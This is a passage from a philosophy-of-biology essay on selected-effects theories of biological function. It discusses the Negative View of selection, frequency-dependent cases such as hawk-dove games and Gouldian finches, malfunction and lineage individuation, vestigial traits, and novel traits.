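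Birch grants that an individual could not have had other parents, but attacks Sober's test. Under that test, selection helps explain why an animal has one trait rather than another only if the animal would have had the other trait under the opposite selection. Birch thinks that tests of this kind fail whenever two obstacles each block the same outcome. Suppose you can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Both problems help explain why you are stuck, although solving only one would not have got you to Paris.

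Birch finds the same pattern in a dark moth with dark parents, in a population where pale moths always die before breeding. If the parents had carried the gene for paleness, this moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. The test therefore implies that its parents' genes do not help explain its color, which is absurd. Birch prefers a method proposed by Michael Strevens, in which we imagine the most plausible history that leads to the other outcome and list what had to change. To get a bat with feathers instead of fur, we would have to change many mutations and also the selection pressures, which would otherwise have eliminated the forms in between. Selection is on the list, so it helps explain why the bat has fur.

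Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, replies that anyone who asks why this moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. Histories in which its parents died childless are therefore irrelevant. In any history where the moth exists and its parents are pale, it is pale too, so the test correctly counts its parents' genes as relevant. Changing the selection pressures can change only whether the moth exists.

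Witteveen's reply also seems to apply to the bat, because the altered selection pressures are needed only to keep the bat's imagined ancestors alive. On the narrow question of why this individual has one trait rather than another, the Negative View has the stronger argument so far, though its advantage depends on origin essentialism, which its opponents have questioned but not replaced.

### Which explanation do functions require?

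Helgeson suggests that some supporters of the Positive View had a different question in mind, namely why an animal has a trait at all, without comparing it to an alternative. He notes that Neander and others thought teleosemantics needed natural selection to answer questions about individuals, but he leaves open whether this means rejecting Sober's view.

The definitions of function do not seem to depend on whether the Negative View is right. Neander's requires that selection favored a certain genotype, which is a fact about past populations that Sober would accept. Millikan's is also compatible with Sober's view, though less obviously. It requires that *this* item exist because of what earlier items did, but that concerns why the item exists, not why it is one way rather than another. Sober allows that past selection helps explain why an organism exists, and your heart would not exist if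 you did not. So your heart exists partly because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood, whichever side is right about the Negative View.

Birch warns that if whatever explains your existence also explained all your traits, you could explain your opposable thumbs by citing the usefulness of your ancestors' appendixes. Millikan's account does not make filtering blood a function of your heart, even though your heart would not exist if your ancestors' kidneys had not filtered their blood. She counts only what earlier hearts did, and hearts have never filtered blood. Her requirement of copying excludes such irrelevant causes, so she doesn't need Sober's kind of contrast.

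Your genes and your development in the womb explain why you in particular have a heart rather than lack one, so etiological theorists have to give up the claim that the heart's function explains this. Teleosemantics doesn't need that claim. If the content of a brain state depends on what states of its type are for, the history of the type is enough to determine that content.

### Where new traits come from

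Some recent critics think that even explanations based on the history of the type overstate the role of selection. Etiological theorists usually accept that functions explain why a trait persists, not how it first arose. Rama starts from this point and argues that persistence depends on development too. A zebra foal, for example, has to grow its own stripes. The calculation above leaves out this process because it is based on the assumption that offspring always have their parents' kind of coat. Organisms also regulate their own interactions with their surroundings, and Rama thinks this activity produces functions, which in turn drive selection. He rejects the view that development is a source of blind variation on which the environment then imposes order.

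Rama states that the criticism applies to the selected-effects theory only if the theory treats selection by the environment as the sole source of adaptation. The theory need not do so. Rama quotes a version from the philosopher Marc Artiga that requires variation, heredity, a difference in reproductive success, and an effect of the trait that contributed to that success. These conditions leave open where the variation came from. If development tends to produce useful variants, selection explains less, but what earlier stripes did to flies would still be among the causes of today's stripes, which is all Garson claimed.

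García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that natural selection does no physical work and is only a passive filter. They recall that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, complained to Darwin in 1866 that the comparison with a breeder suggested that nature actively chooses. In their view, organisms do the work, which includes producing more offspring than will survive. Without that surplus, there would be nothing to filter. The zebra calculation represents all of this work by the number 1.05, which measures how much better striped zebras did but not how a zebra turns grass into foals.

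The two authors conclude that selection presupposes working parts and so cannot give parts their functions. They also see a vicious regress. If a heart gets its function from the selected effects of earlier hearts, and those effects were functional only because of hearts earlier still, the origin of the function is never explained. They prefer to define function by the work an organism does from moment to moment to maintain itself and reproduce.

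There is no regress, because the etiological definitions refer to what earlier hearts *did*, not to what they were *for*. The first tube that moved blood around an animal's body could do so before moving blood was its function. But the theory also implies that a useful new organ has no function in the first animal to have it, an odd result that García-Valdecasas and Deacon list among the standard complaints against the theory.

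Critics also argue that functions defined by history have no effects of their own. This is true, but less damaging than it sounds. A heart's pumping moves blood, and the fact that the heart is *for* pumping does not move any more. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock, which is also a matter of history. Calling a rock igneous is informative because it means the rock formed from molten material, even though that fact does not add to the rock's weight.

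## Does that explanation hold in realistic cases of evolution?

In the zebra calculation, stripes gave the same 5% advantage in every generation. Real advantages vary, and sometimes a trait loses its advantage by becoming common. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue that functions explain traits only under restrictive assumptions, mainly that a trait competes in uniform surroundings. They are criticizing the selected-effects theory, which is the main etiological theory and includes Neander's definition. One of them, Paul Griffiths, defended a version of the theory in 1993.

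In their view, the theory's defenders confuse the question of in which circumstances a trait gave its bearers more offspring than their rivals had with the question of why the trait evolved. A statement of function describes those circumstances, and the defenders assume that it also explains why the trait evolved.

To test the assumption, the group condensed several published definitions, including Millikan's and Neander's, into four conditions. Roughly, an effect is a trait's function if:

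- ancestors varied in the trait;
- those with the trait produced the effect more often than those without it;
- producing the effect gave some of them more offspring than they would have had with an alternative trait;
- this advantage influenced how common the trait is now.

Zebra stripes meet these conditions and pose no problem for the explanation as long as the flies' preferences never change. But suppose the flies evolve too, and each specializes in either striped or plain animals. Most animals are plain, so most flies specialize in plain ones, and the first striped zebras escape them. Stripes work here because they are rare. If they became common, more flies would specialize in stripes, which would then attract bites. The zebra population could even alternate between mostly striped and mostly plain, with stripes harming their bearers about half the time.

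The four conditions still imply that stripes are for deterring flies, and the function statement leaves out that this depends on rarity. Christie and colleagues say such mutual adjustment is common in nature, for example between cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks, though they do not claim that zebras really evolved this way.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. The textbook model is the hawk–dove game, in which pairs of animals meet at random and compete for a prize. Suppose the prize gives an animal 2 more offspring and an injury gives it 6 fewer. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each. A hawk facing a dove takes the whole prize, so the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other is injured, so on average each gets (2 − 6)/2 = −2.

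If a fraction h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: 2(1 − h) − 2h = 2 − 4h

dove: 1(1 − h) + 0h = 1 − h

When hawks make up 10% of the population, they average a payoff of 1.6 and doves average 0.9, so hawks become more common. When hawks make up half, they average 0 and doves average 0.5, so hawks become rarer. When hawks make up one third, both types average 2/3. This mix is stable because whichever type falls below its share does better and becomes more common again.

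By the four conditions, the function of fighting is to take prizes from doves. This statement reflects the 2 that a hawk gets from a dove but leaves out the −2 that hawks get from each other, which we need to explain why hawks stop spreading at one third of the population. If an injury subtracted only 1, two hawks would average 0.5 each. Hawks would then do better than doves at every frequency and eventually replace them, but the function of fighting would be the same.

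Christie and colleagues found a real example in the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches produce more testosterone than black-headed ones and drive them out of nesting holes. But when red-heads are common, they spend so much time and energy fighting one another that they raise fewer young. Wild populations have about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one.

The function of the extra testosterone would be to defeat rivals for nesting holes. This function does not explain why a quarter of the finches are red-headed, or why the two types coexist. Even to explain why there are any red-heads, we have to mention the black-heads, because in models of the finches red-heads cannot sustain a population without them.

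The group also imagines red-heads settling an empty region, with a few black-heads arriving later. The red-heads' share would fall from 100% until it reached the stable mix. They would never do better than black-heads during that fall, so by the four conditions their testosterone would have no function, even though it would have the same effects as in any other population.

### Seeds that wait

Conditions can also vary for reasons unrelated to how common a trait is. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. One kind of plant has a relative output of 1 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, for an average of 0.75. A more cautious kind has an output of 0.71 every year. The cautious plants have the lower average, but growth multiplies from year to year. Over one good and one bad year, the first kind is multiplied by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the cautious kind by 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.504. If the two start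 out equally common, after fifty good years and fifty bad ones there are about 50% more cautious plants. Biologists call this strategy *bet-hedging*.

Some annual plants hedge by producing seeds that germinate in different years. If drought kills every seedling one year, a plant whose seeds all germinated that spring loses all of them, while a plant that held back half its seeds still has that half.

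Millikan explains how a trait performs its function in terms of *Normal conditions*, the conditions in which earlier tokens of the trait performed it. The Normal conditions for sperm include the presence of an egg, although most sperm never reach one. Christie and colleagues argue that this idea cannot account for the seeds. Treating a good year as the Normal condition leaves out the droughts that the seeds survived by staying in the ground, while treating a drought as the Normal condition leaves out the good years in which they grew. The real explanation includes both kinds of year and how often each occurs.

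Shea (2022) gives a good answer in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* A single seed has the function of germinating in a particular year, but the parent plant also has the trait of producing a mixture of seeds. That trait's function is to produce the mixture, which was useful because the weather varied from year to year. Variable weather is therefore one of the Normal conditions if we choose the parent plant's trait. The frequency-dependent cases are harder, because no similar change of trait brings in everything that the function statement leaves out.

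### How much must a function explain?

Matthewson and Lean (2022), in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, introduced eight commentaries on the paper. Several commentators thought it set too high a standard for functions. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, agrees that defeating rivals does not fully explain the red-heads' testosterone. But functions do not fully explain traits in the simple cases either. A complete explanation of zebra stripes would also cover the genetics of coats, the alternatives that were available and much else. Okasha argues that the most important point is that a population's full history settles what its traits are for, without reference to anyone's purposes. Different histories can give a trait the same function, whether an injury lowers fitness by 1 or 6, for example, so we can't work out the history from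 the function, but the theory doesn't require us to.

Christie and colleagues anticipated this reply and think it concedes too much. If a function only has to be relevant to explaining a trait, the functions that rival theories identify can meet that requirement too. For example, whatever a part does to keep an organism alive is surely relevant to why the part exists. They add that thudding would be a function of the heart after all, because it is useful to doctors.

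The point about rival theories is fair, but the point about thudding is not. Their own conditions require that ancestors varied in the trait and that those with it did better because of the effect. So stethoscopes would give hearts the function of thudding only if people had inherited differences in how audible their hearts were, and those with louder hearts had left more children because doctors could hear them.

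Justine Kingsbury, one of the editors of *Millikan and Her Critics*, thinks that Christie and colleagues have changed the question. They ask why a quarter of the finches have high testosterone, while Millikan and Neander were concerned with the parts of individuals. A particular finch has high testosterone partly because its ancestors won nesting holes with it. But if Sober's Negative View is right, those wins do not explain why this particular finch has it. It is safer to keep the question about the type and ask, more modestly, why red-heads haven't died out. Part of the answer is that red-heads win nesting holes from black-heads, whatever share of the population red-heads make up.

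The hawk–dove numbers support this. A hawk in the stable mix averages a payoff of 2/3. If it still fought other hawks but could take nothing from doves, it would average (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(0) = −2/3, and selection would soon eliminate such hawks. Okasha reasons similarly about the red-heads that settled an empty region. Their share has only fallen, but once it reaches the stable mix, winning nesting holes keeps them in the population. If selection for an effect includes selection that maintains a trait, their testosterone has a function.

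Another commentator suggests that the trouble with the finches comes from comparing the wrong birds. Red-heads persisted by being better than other red-heads at taking over nesting holes, since black-heads do not try to take them over. This correction is useful, but it makes the function depend on whether there were less effective red-heads in the past. There probably were, but the claim would need evidence.

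Okasha also raises a difficulty that Christie and colleagues overlooked. In another version of the game, every animal inherits the same strategy, which is to fight in one third of its encounters. An animal that fights might then descend entirely from animals that never happened to fight. The same can happen with water fleas. The young of some species grow small spikes, called neck-teeth, if they detect chemicals from predators, so a water flea might have neck-teeth even if none of its direct ancestors did. Okasha's solution is to count what the trait did for other members of the ancestral population as well as for direct ancestors. The change is small, but it means a trait can get its function from what it did for animals outside an individual's own line of descent.

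### Populations that never settle

Okasha thinks the theory applies wherever frequency-dependent selection leads to a stable mix, as it does with hawks and doves. The male side-blotched lizards of California never reach a stable mix. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue-throated males defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate. Yellow does better than orange, orange better than blue, and blue better than yellow, so each type in turn becomes common and then rare.

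Okasha's intuition is that none of the three strategies has a function, because at any time most males are using one that is becoming less common. The theory implies that all three have functions, since each had some effect that helped it while it was spreading. Requiring a strategy to be useful now would avoid this implication, but strategies would then gain and lose functions as the population cycled.

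Shea is more willing to allow functions here. Orange males lose to yellow ones but beat blue ones, and their success against blue may keep them from dying out. Shea's view seems better. Okasha himself allowed that the red-heads' testosterone could have the function of winning nesting holes because winning them keeps red-heads in the population, even if their share had only ever fallen. Beating blue males does the same for orange males. It can't explain their numbers in a year when they are declining, but it helps explain why orange males still exist.

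### Weak selection and luck

John Matthewson, who co-wrote the introduction to the commentaries, had earlier raised a different problem: natural selection comes in degrees, but function does not seem to. Hairs in the nostrils keep out some dust, and people without them might get a few more infections. A faulty channel for moving chloride through cell membranes causes cystic fibrosis, which is far more harmful. Selection has therefore favored working chloride channels much more strongly than nostril hairs. Yet we say that both have a function, not that the hairs have only a little of one.

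The theory's defenders could require a minimum strength of selection, but Matthewson sees no biological reason to choose one minimum over another. He is more sympathetic to the idea that functions also come in degrees, though he acknowledges that this would be awkward. It is hard to see what it would mean for a part to be slightly supposed to do something, or for a brain state to have its content only to some extent.

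Kingsbury answers that the only natural place to draw the line is between no selection and some. On this view, any amount of selection for an effect makes it a function, and we take little interest in the minor ones. This adds many functions, but not every useful effect becomes one. Holding up glasses still would not be a function of noses, because people without noses have not had fewer children as a result of having nowhere to rest their glasses.

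Chance makes the line harder to defend. Suppose a new variant appears in one member of a population of 100. If it makes no difference to reproduction, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. If it increases the number of offspring its bearers have by 0.1%, the standard formula in population genetics gives a chance of about 1.1%. If such a variant spreads to the whole population, this is mostly due to luck.

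Christie and colleagues note that the slight benefit would still be a function under Griffiths's definition, and possibly under Godfrey-Smith's. Millikan and Neander seem to require more, but they don't say how large a role the effect must have played.

Kingsbury's answer still seems the best available, provided that we separate whether a trait has a function from how well that function explains why the trait is there. There either was or wasn't selection for an effect, but how much that selection explains varies. The drawback is that "it is there because it does that" becomes a weak explanation for some traits that have functions. Extra functions would also mean extra ways to malfunction, which is a problem for anyone who defines disease as malfunction. Extra functions are less of a problem for Millikan's theory of content, which relies on particular functions of beliefs and is unaffected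 if beliefs have others too.

### Why signals are especially exposed

Christie and colleagues think their objection is most serious for representation, which many philosophers wanted the theory to explain. Sending a signal is useful only if others respond to it, and responding is useful only if the signals are reliable enough. Senders and receivers are therefore part of the environment in which each other's behavior evolves. In simulations, whether signaling evolves at all can depend heavily on the initial mix of behaviors. When the interests of senders and receivers conflict, the mix may fluctuate forever.

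The simple picture of selection works best when one side does not adapt. The flowers of the orchid *Ophrys speculum* look and smell like female wasps and so attract males, whose way of finding mates has barely changed in response. We can easily say what the flower's scent is for, but this kind of deception is an awkward model for communication in general.

Okasha replies with a simple game. The world is in one of two states, which only the sender can see. The sender gives one of two signals, and the receiver chooses one of two actions. Both score 1 if the action suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Once all senders use one signal for the first state and the other for the second, and all receivers act accordingly, everyone scores 1 every time. A sender that swapped the signals would score 0, so the arrangement is stable. Each signal then has a clear function, which is to make the receiver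 do what suits the state.

When there are two equally likely states, populations in the standard model always evolve full signaling, in which each state has its own signal. With three or more states, they sometimes end up using one signal for several states. Okasha thinks these failures are only a small problem for teleosemantics, because in most such cases the signals have no content to explain.

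That answer is too hasty for signals that cover several states, since they can still carry useful information. In an account Shea developed with Rosa Cao and Godfrey-Smith, the content of such a signal is divided among the states in different proportions. Shea also doubts that signals within an animal evolve in such complicated ways. This doubt is reasonable, because the parts of one body usually benefit from the same offspring, so selection is less likely to favor deception between them. But the parts still have to evolve to fit one another.

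Shea's main reply is that a theory of content needs to specify only what counted as success and which conditions made success possible, not the full story of how a trait evolved. Suppose a state in a red-headed finch's brain makes the finch attack the bird at a nesting hole. Such attacks helped the finch's ancestors when the other bird was a black-head that gave way, so on Shea's account the state represents that a bird of that kind is present. Harmful fights with other red-heads help explain why only a quarter of the finches are red-headed. The theory of content can count these fights as cases in which the state was wrong because it leaves them out of the function.

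In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, Dewey grants that functions were never supposed to explain the whole course of evolution, but asks why we should single out the helpful effects. In the hawk–dove game, the payoff of −2 matters as much as the payoff of 2 to how many hawks there are. One answer is that only helpful effects could plausibly be functions. Dewey objects that this takes the importance of functions for granted, when selection was supposed to explain it.

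Neander instead argued that biologists can generalize only about working parts, because these are much alike, while parts can go wrong in endless ways. Dewey thinks this also assumes that working parts deserve the special attention. Neander said working parts are alike because selection has spread many useful traits to nearly every member of a species, but this does not happen with hawks and doves.

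Dewey takes the answer from representation more seriously. If we need functions to explain how states can be right or wrong, we have a reason to single out past successes. But this reason covers only the functions that representations depend on, so it does not apply to zebra stripes, which do not represent anything. Dewey also doubts that it extends to thoughts about things without causes or effects, such as abstract properties.

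This is a serious loss for anyone who hoped that selection alone would show why functions matter throughout biology and medicine. Defenders of teleosemantics can accept it, but then they can't cite evolutionary biology as independent support for giving past successes a special status. They have to show that giving them this status produces a good theory of content, which is the test that Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford set for Millikan's definition.

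## What becomes of a function when a part breaks, falls out of use or takes on new work?

Past success helps explain why people have hearts and kidneys, but some hearts and kidneys fail. Glomerulonephritis inflames the kidney's filters, and multiple sclerosis strips away myelin, the coating that lets nerve fibers conduct signals efficiently. Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that knowledge of such failures guides medical research and treatment. Parts can also stop being useful, as an emu's wings seem to have, or take on new work, as a penguin's have. Anyone who defines function by history has to decide what in that history counts in these cases.

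Etiological theorists hold that a heart that can no longer pump is still for pumping because it belongs to a *lineage*, a chain of hearts linked by inheritance, in which selection favored earlier hearts for pumping blood. This makes breakage look like the easiest of the three cases, but the explanation assumes that a heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and critics doubt that these theorists are entitled to assume it.

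### Is a broken heart still a heart?

Paul Davies argued in 2000 that malfunction is impossible on etiological theories. He distinguished a general kind of trait, such as the wing color of peppered moths, from the variant that selection favored. In woods blackened by soot, birds overlooked dark moths, so dark wings spread. Pale wings belong to the same general kind but are not the favored variant, so they are not broken dark wings. Davies treated hearts the same way. Selection favored hearts that could pump, so only hearts that can pump belong to the kind that has the function. A heart that cannot pump therefore has no function to fail at.

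Davies's argument is weakest for hearts that once worked. A heart that pumped for sixty years before failing had the property that selection favored. Davies must therefore also assume that a part leaves its kind as soon as it loses that property, which the etiological definitions do not imply.

Hearts that are defective from birth need a different answer. About one person in 100,000 has Holt–Oram syndrome, in which a fault in a gene called TBX5 often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart still grew by the inherited process that builds hearts, with one gene altered. That process is common today because most of the hearts it built in the past pumped well, even though some did not. Its ancestry therefore makes the defective heart a faulty product of the process that selection favored, whereas a pale moth with only pale ancestors is a normal product of a different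 process.

Ancestry doesn't give a kind of part, such as the eye, a sharp boundary. If development goes badly enough, the result is just a lump of tissue, and Millikan accepts that it can be vague whether something is a malformed eye or a misplaced lump. That seems right, since anatomists would also have trouble classifying it.

### Which comes first, the type or the function?

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, argues that the etiological theory is circular. It explains the function of one heart by what other hearts did, so it needs a way to tell which other parts are hearts. Appearance is a poor guide, since a fish's heart has two chambers and a human heart has four. Nanay thinks the most plausible way is to identify hearts as the parts whose function is to pump blood. Neander herself wrote that most biological categories "are only definable in functional terms".

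Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the alleged circle as two explanations that rely on each other. An organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favored hearts for pumping, and it is a heart because it has that function.

Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 that the theory needs only ancestry and selection, without a prior list of types. Their reply amounts to a procedure:

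1. Take a particular part, such as one person's heart, and trace it back through the parts it descends from, such as the mother's heart and the grandmother's.
2. Find out which effects selection favored along this lineage, and cut the lineage wherever selection for an effect starts or stops.
3. Find the segment that contains the part. The effect that selection favored there is the part's function, and the parts in that segment all belong to one type.

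The procedure settles type and function together, from facts about selection, so neither has to come first.

Penguin flippers evolved from the wings of flying birds, which evolved from the front legs of reptiles and, before that, the fins of fish. In the flying ancestors, selection favored forelimbs that kept a bird in the air. Later it favored forelimbs that drove the bird through water instead. The most recent period of selection settles what a part is for, so a living penguin's flippers are for swimming, and its inability to fly is not a malfunction. These periods can overlap. Puffins use their wings both to fly and to swim, and if the ancestors of penguins went through a similar stage, their forelimbs had both functions for a time.

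Lineages also branch. Like other mammals, most people make much less lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after infancy. In some populations that kept dairy animals, selection favored adults who continued to make it. *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (Nanay 2012) reports Neander and Rosenberg's view that an adult's lactose intolerance can be normal given that person's ethnicity. The procedure supports their view if the person comes from a branch in which selection for digesting milk in adulthood never began.

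Nanay replies that Neander and Rosenberg have only moved the circularity, because tracing a man's heart back to his mother's requires us to pick out the right organ in her body, and we do that by recognizing it as a heart. This reply is harder to dismiss because Rosenberg and Neander (2009) had themselves argued, in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, that a great many judgments of *homology*, or sameness by descent, rest on prior judgments about function.

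Capraru answers that we can build a lineage one generation at a time. The bones in a mammal's ear share a lineage with the jaw bones of early four-legged animals, which in turn share one with the gill arches of jawless fish. Even if we can't say what makes something an ear bone without mentioning hearing, we can link one animal's ear bones to its parents' simply because inherited developmental mechanisms of the same sort produced both. Biologists can describe these mechanisms physically and chemically, as genes and signals between cells. The mechanisms may change completely over millions of years, but they hardly change between parent and child. A chain of such steps connects a living person's kidney to that of a primate ten million years ago, with no need to compare the two directly.

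This answer works because it relies on descent rather than resemblance. A descendant of a descendant is always a descendant, but in a long chain each part can closely resemble the next while the last looks nothing like the first.

The single steps are still a difficulty. TBX5 helps to build the arms as well as the heart, so inheriting it doesn't link a child's heart to the mother's heart any more than to her arms. We have to describe more of the process, including where in the embryo the organ forms and from which cells. This description is long, but it doesn't mention functions, so the charge of circularity fails.

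### Functions as dispositions

A part's lineage determines what it is supposed to do, but not what counts as a failure to do it. Garson holds that functions are activities, and that a part is dysfunctional only if something about its own makeup prevents it from performing them. In *Biological functions and dysfunctions*, Hundertmark and van den Bos (2024) propose instead that functions are dispositions (standing abilities or tendencies) for which selection favored the trait. On their view, a part is dysfunctional if it lacks such a disposition.

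One advantage they see is that dysfunction can come in degrees. The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, normally pushes out more than half of its blood with each beat. In severe heart failure it may push out only a quarter. Such a heart still pumps, but much less well. Its function is pumping whether it falls short by a little or a lot, so the function itself does not have to come in degrees, an idea that seemed awkward when John Matthewson raised it.

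The account also covers failures caused by a part's surroundings. A thing can lose an ability without changing internally, as a key does when someone changes the lock. Healthy lungs under water have arguably lost the ability to supply oxygen in the same way. Hundertmark and van den Bos count such failures as dysfunctions but not malfunctions, because the parts are not defective. Distinguishing the two helps in choosing a remedy, since a drowning swimmer needs air, while someone with pneumonia needs treatment for the lungs.

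We cannot answer Davies's objection by appealing to dispositions alone, because a heart that cannot pump lacks the disposition to pump. We still need its lineage to explain why it is supposed to have that disposition.

Not every dysfunction is a disease. A dead cell in a healthy body has failed to do its work, but nobody would call the person ill. *A domino theory of disease* proposes that diseases are dysfunctions that cause other traits to fail too. This would help with the worry that a theory with many minor functions implies many minor diseases. A person with a useless hair in one nostril would have a dysfunction but no disease, as long as it caused nothing else to go wrong.

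### Parts that fall out of use

Emus have tiny wings and cannot fly, but they descend from birds that could. If selection at any time in the past is enough for a function, emu wings are for flying and every emu has two malfunctioning wings. Biologists instead call the wings *vestigial*, meaning that they are remnants of parts that no longer do what they once did. Buller (1998) points out in *Etiological Theories of Function* that most etiological theorists allow for such parts by counting only recent selection.

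Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith both define functions by recent selection. On Griffiths's 1993 definition, a trait's function is the effect we have to mention to explain, by selection, why some members of the population still have the trait. The recent period he has in mind is long enough for mutations to have produced variants that would have made the trait dwindle if it had been doing nothing useful. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition identifies a trait's functions with the dispositions that explain why selection has recently maintained it.

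On both definitions, emu wings are no longer for flying, because flying has played no part in maintaining them. They could still have some other function, as could the human appendix. Darwin thought the appendix was the remnant of a larger organ that had helped our ancestors digest plants. Some biologists now think it shelters useful bacteria, which can repopulate the gut after an illness. If selection has maintained the appendix for this reason, it has a function, though not its original one. If nothing the appendix does has helped to maintain it, it has no function, so an idle appendix is not malfunctioning.

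Selection still acts on a trait that everyone has, because mutations keep producing defective versions and selection removes them. Suppose all zebras have stripes, which deter flies and so let them leave 5% more offspring than plain zebras would, and a mutation makes one foal in 100,000 plain although its parents are striped. Plain zebras then increase only until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, which happens when about one zebra in 4,800 is plain. If the flies disappeared and stripes had no other benefit, plain zebras would make up half the population after about 69,000 generations. (The calculation ignores chance and mutations that restore stripes.) Deterring flies therefore explains why nearly all zebras still have stripes, even though the proportion has stopped changing.

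Defining function by recent selection alone admits some unwelcome functions. Buller describes the segregation distorter, a gene in fruit flies. An ordinary gene that a male carries in one copy ends up in half of his sperm. The distorter disables sperm that carry the alternative version, so it ends up in 95 to 99% of the working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed.

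The sabotage explains why the gene persists, but biologists don't call sabotage the gene's function. Godfrey-Smith therefore added that, to have a function, a trait must belong to a larger system and contribute to that system's fitness. Neander's definition already required a contribution to the fitness of the organism's ancestors.

### When there are no rivals to select against

Selection can maintain a trait only if worse variants sometimes appear. In a small herd of zebras that produces 300 foals in each generation, the mutation for plain coats would appear only about once in 330 generations, so 200 generations would more likely than not pass without a plain foal. Stripes would still deter flies and help zebras survive, but there would be no selection for deterring flies because every zebra had stripes. If "recent" meant the last 200 generations, stripes would have lost their function.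 They could regain it when a plain foal was born and died of fly bites, although the stripes hadn't changed.

Griffiths's way of measuring time removes much of this problem. Where mutations are rare or populations small, a useless trait takes longer to dwindle, so his definition covers a longer period. But even a period long enough for us to *expect* variants may contain none.

Buller thinks traits without rivals are common. He cites the biologist John Endler's 1986 survey of studies of selection in wild populations, which had found selection for many features of bodily form, few physiological features and almost no biochemical ones. Buller infers that physiology and biochemistry vary less. He adds that selection also requires variants to compete in the same environment. If two groups with different variants live in different places, one may do better only because its surroundings are easier.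 He compares this to two people trying to lift identical chairs, one of which is bolted to the floor.

The survey is weak evidence, because a beak is much easier to measure in the wild than an enzyme. Inherited diseases such as phenylketonuria, in which an enzyme works poorly or not at all, show that biochemical traits do vary. Variation is hard to avoid in a species as numerous as ours. Each baby has around 70 new single-letter changes in its DNA, so the roughly 130 million births a year produce about 9 billion new changes. That is roughly the number of different single-letter changes possible in the human genome. Traits without rivals are more likely in small populations, but a theory of function has to cover those too.

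The philosopher Peter Schwartz proposed a definition based on *continuing usefulness*. A trait has a function if selection once favored it for some effect and that effect has recently been useful to its bearers, even if there has been no recent selection. The small herd's stripes still have their function, since they spread by deterring flies and still deter them. Emu wings no longer have the function of enabling flight, because emus don't fly.

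Buller calls definitions that require selection over alternatives the *strong* etiological theory and defends a *weak* theory that drops this requirement. On the weak theory, an inherited trait has the function of producing an effect if earlier tokens of the trait contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect, and so helped to bring about later tokens.

One of Buller's arguments concerns parts within parts. Suppose selection favored one version of an organ over others, but all the versions shared a certain valve. There was selection for the organ but never for the valve, so on the strong theory the valve has no function, even if the organ cannot work without it. He holds that functions should "trickle in" from the organ to its components.

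Buller argues that the strong theory itself relies on contributions to fitness. A polar bear's warm coat is also heavy, so to say that selection favored it for warmth, we have to know that warmth, and not weight, helped bears survive. We learn this by analyzing what each effect contributes to an animal's survival and reproduction, which is Cummins's method for identifying causal-role functions. Buller applies the method to ancestors, so a diseased kidney has the function of filtering blood even though it contributes nothing now.

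The argument from polar bears shows that selection for an effect requires a contribution to fitness, but not that such a contribution is enough to give a part a function. There is reason to doubt that it is enough. Suppose a man's glasses let him see an approaching truck, and he later had children. His nose contributed to his fitness by holding up the glasses, and his children inherited similar noses. The weak theory seems to imply that their noses are for holding up glasses.

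Buller's attempt to keep the theory from being too liberal does not exclude noses that hold up glasses. Flying fish must return to the water to survive, and their weight brings them back. The biologist George Williams thought it absurd to call this a function of the fish's weight, and Buller agrees, because no gene could make a fish weightless. But genes do affect whether a nose can hold up glasses. Without a limit to the recent past, the weak theory also implies that emu wings are for flying, since flight contributed to the fitness of the emu's ancestors.

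Schwartz's definition does not give noses the function of holding up glasses, because selection never favored them for that, or emu wings the function of flight, because emus no longer fly. It does not cover the unvarying valve, but we could extend it slightly by giving a component the function of contributing to whatever selection favored the whole organ for.

The weak theory keeps one advantage in the evidence it requires. *Do ecosystems have functions?* points out that under the selected-effects theory, the functions physiologists assign are tentative until someone shows that selection favored the trait for the effect in question. Buller would ask physiologists to show only that the trait is hereditary and that the effect helped the organism's ancestors, which is closer to what they usually look for.

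### New work

On etiological theories, a useful new part has no function in the first animal to have it, which critics find odd. Buller defends this result with an imaginary species whose sperm only fertilize eggs, until a mutation gives one male some "killer" sperm that destroy the sperm of rivals, so that he leaves more offspring. Buller points out that this male has killer sperm only by luck, while his sons have them partly because of what the killer sperm did for their father. On the weak theory, killing rival sperm is therefore a function in the sons but not in the father. The strong theory also requires that selection favored killer sperm over the alternative. One male's success could be due to chance, so on that theory it may be impossible to say in which generation the function began.

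Most mutations modify a part that already has a function. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue in *Selection is Inescapable* that the modified part inherits that function. Early eyes were patches of cells that detected light. When a mutation folded such a patch inward, the animal could also tell where the light was coming from. The first folded patch was still for detecting light, and its sensitivity to direction was a lucky benefit. Once selection had favored folded patches because they revealed the direction of light, revealing it became their function.

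They were answering the philosophers Dong and Piccinini, who had called novel mutations "clearly functional". In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini concede that these are good points but maintain that their rival account, which defines functions by contributions to goals, handles new traits better.

A mutation can be useful because it stops a part from performing its inherited function. The first adults who kept making lactase did so because a genetic switch failed to turn production down. Suppose earlier selection had favored the switch for turning production down. Then the switch malfunctioned in those adults, and the malfunction benefited any of them who had milk to drink. This is possible because performing a function isn't always beneficial. In those adults' descendants, selection favored the altered switch for keeping lactase in production, so that became its function.

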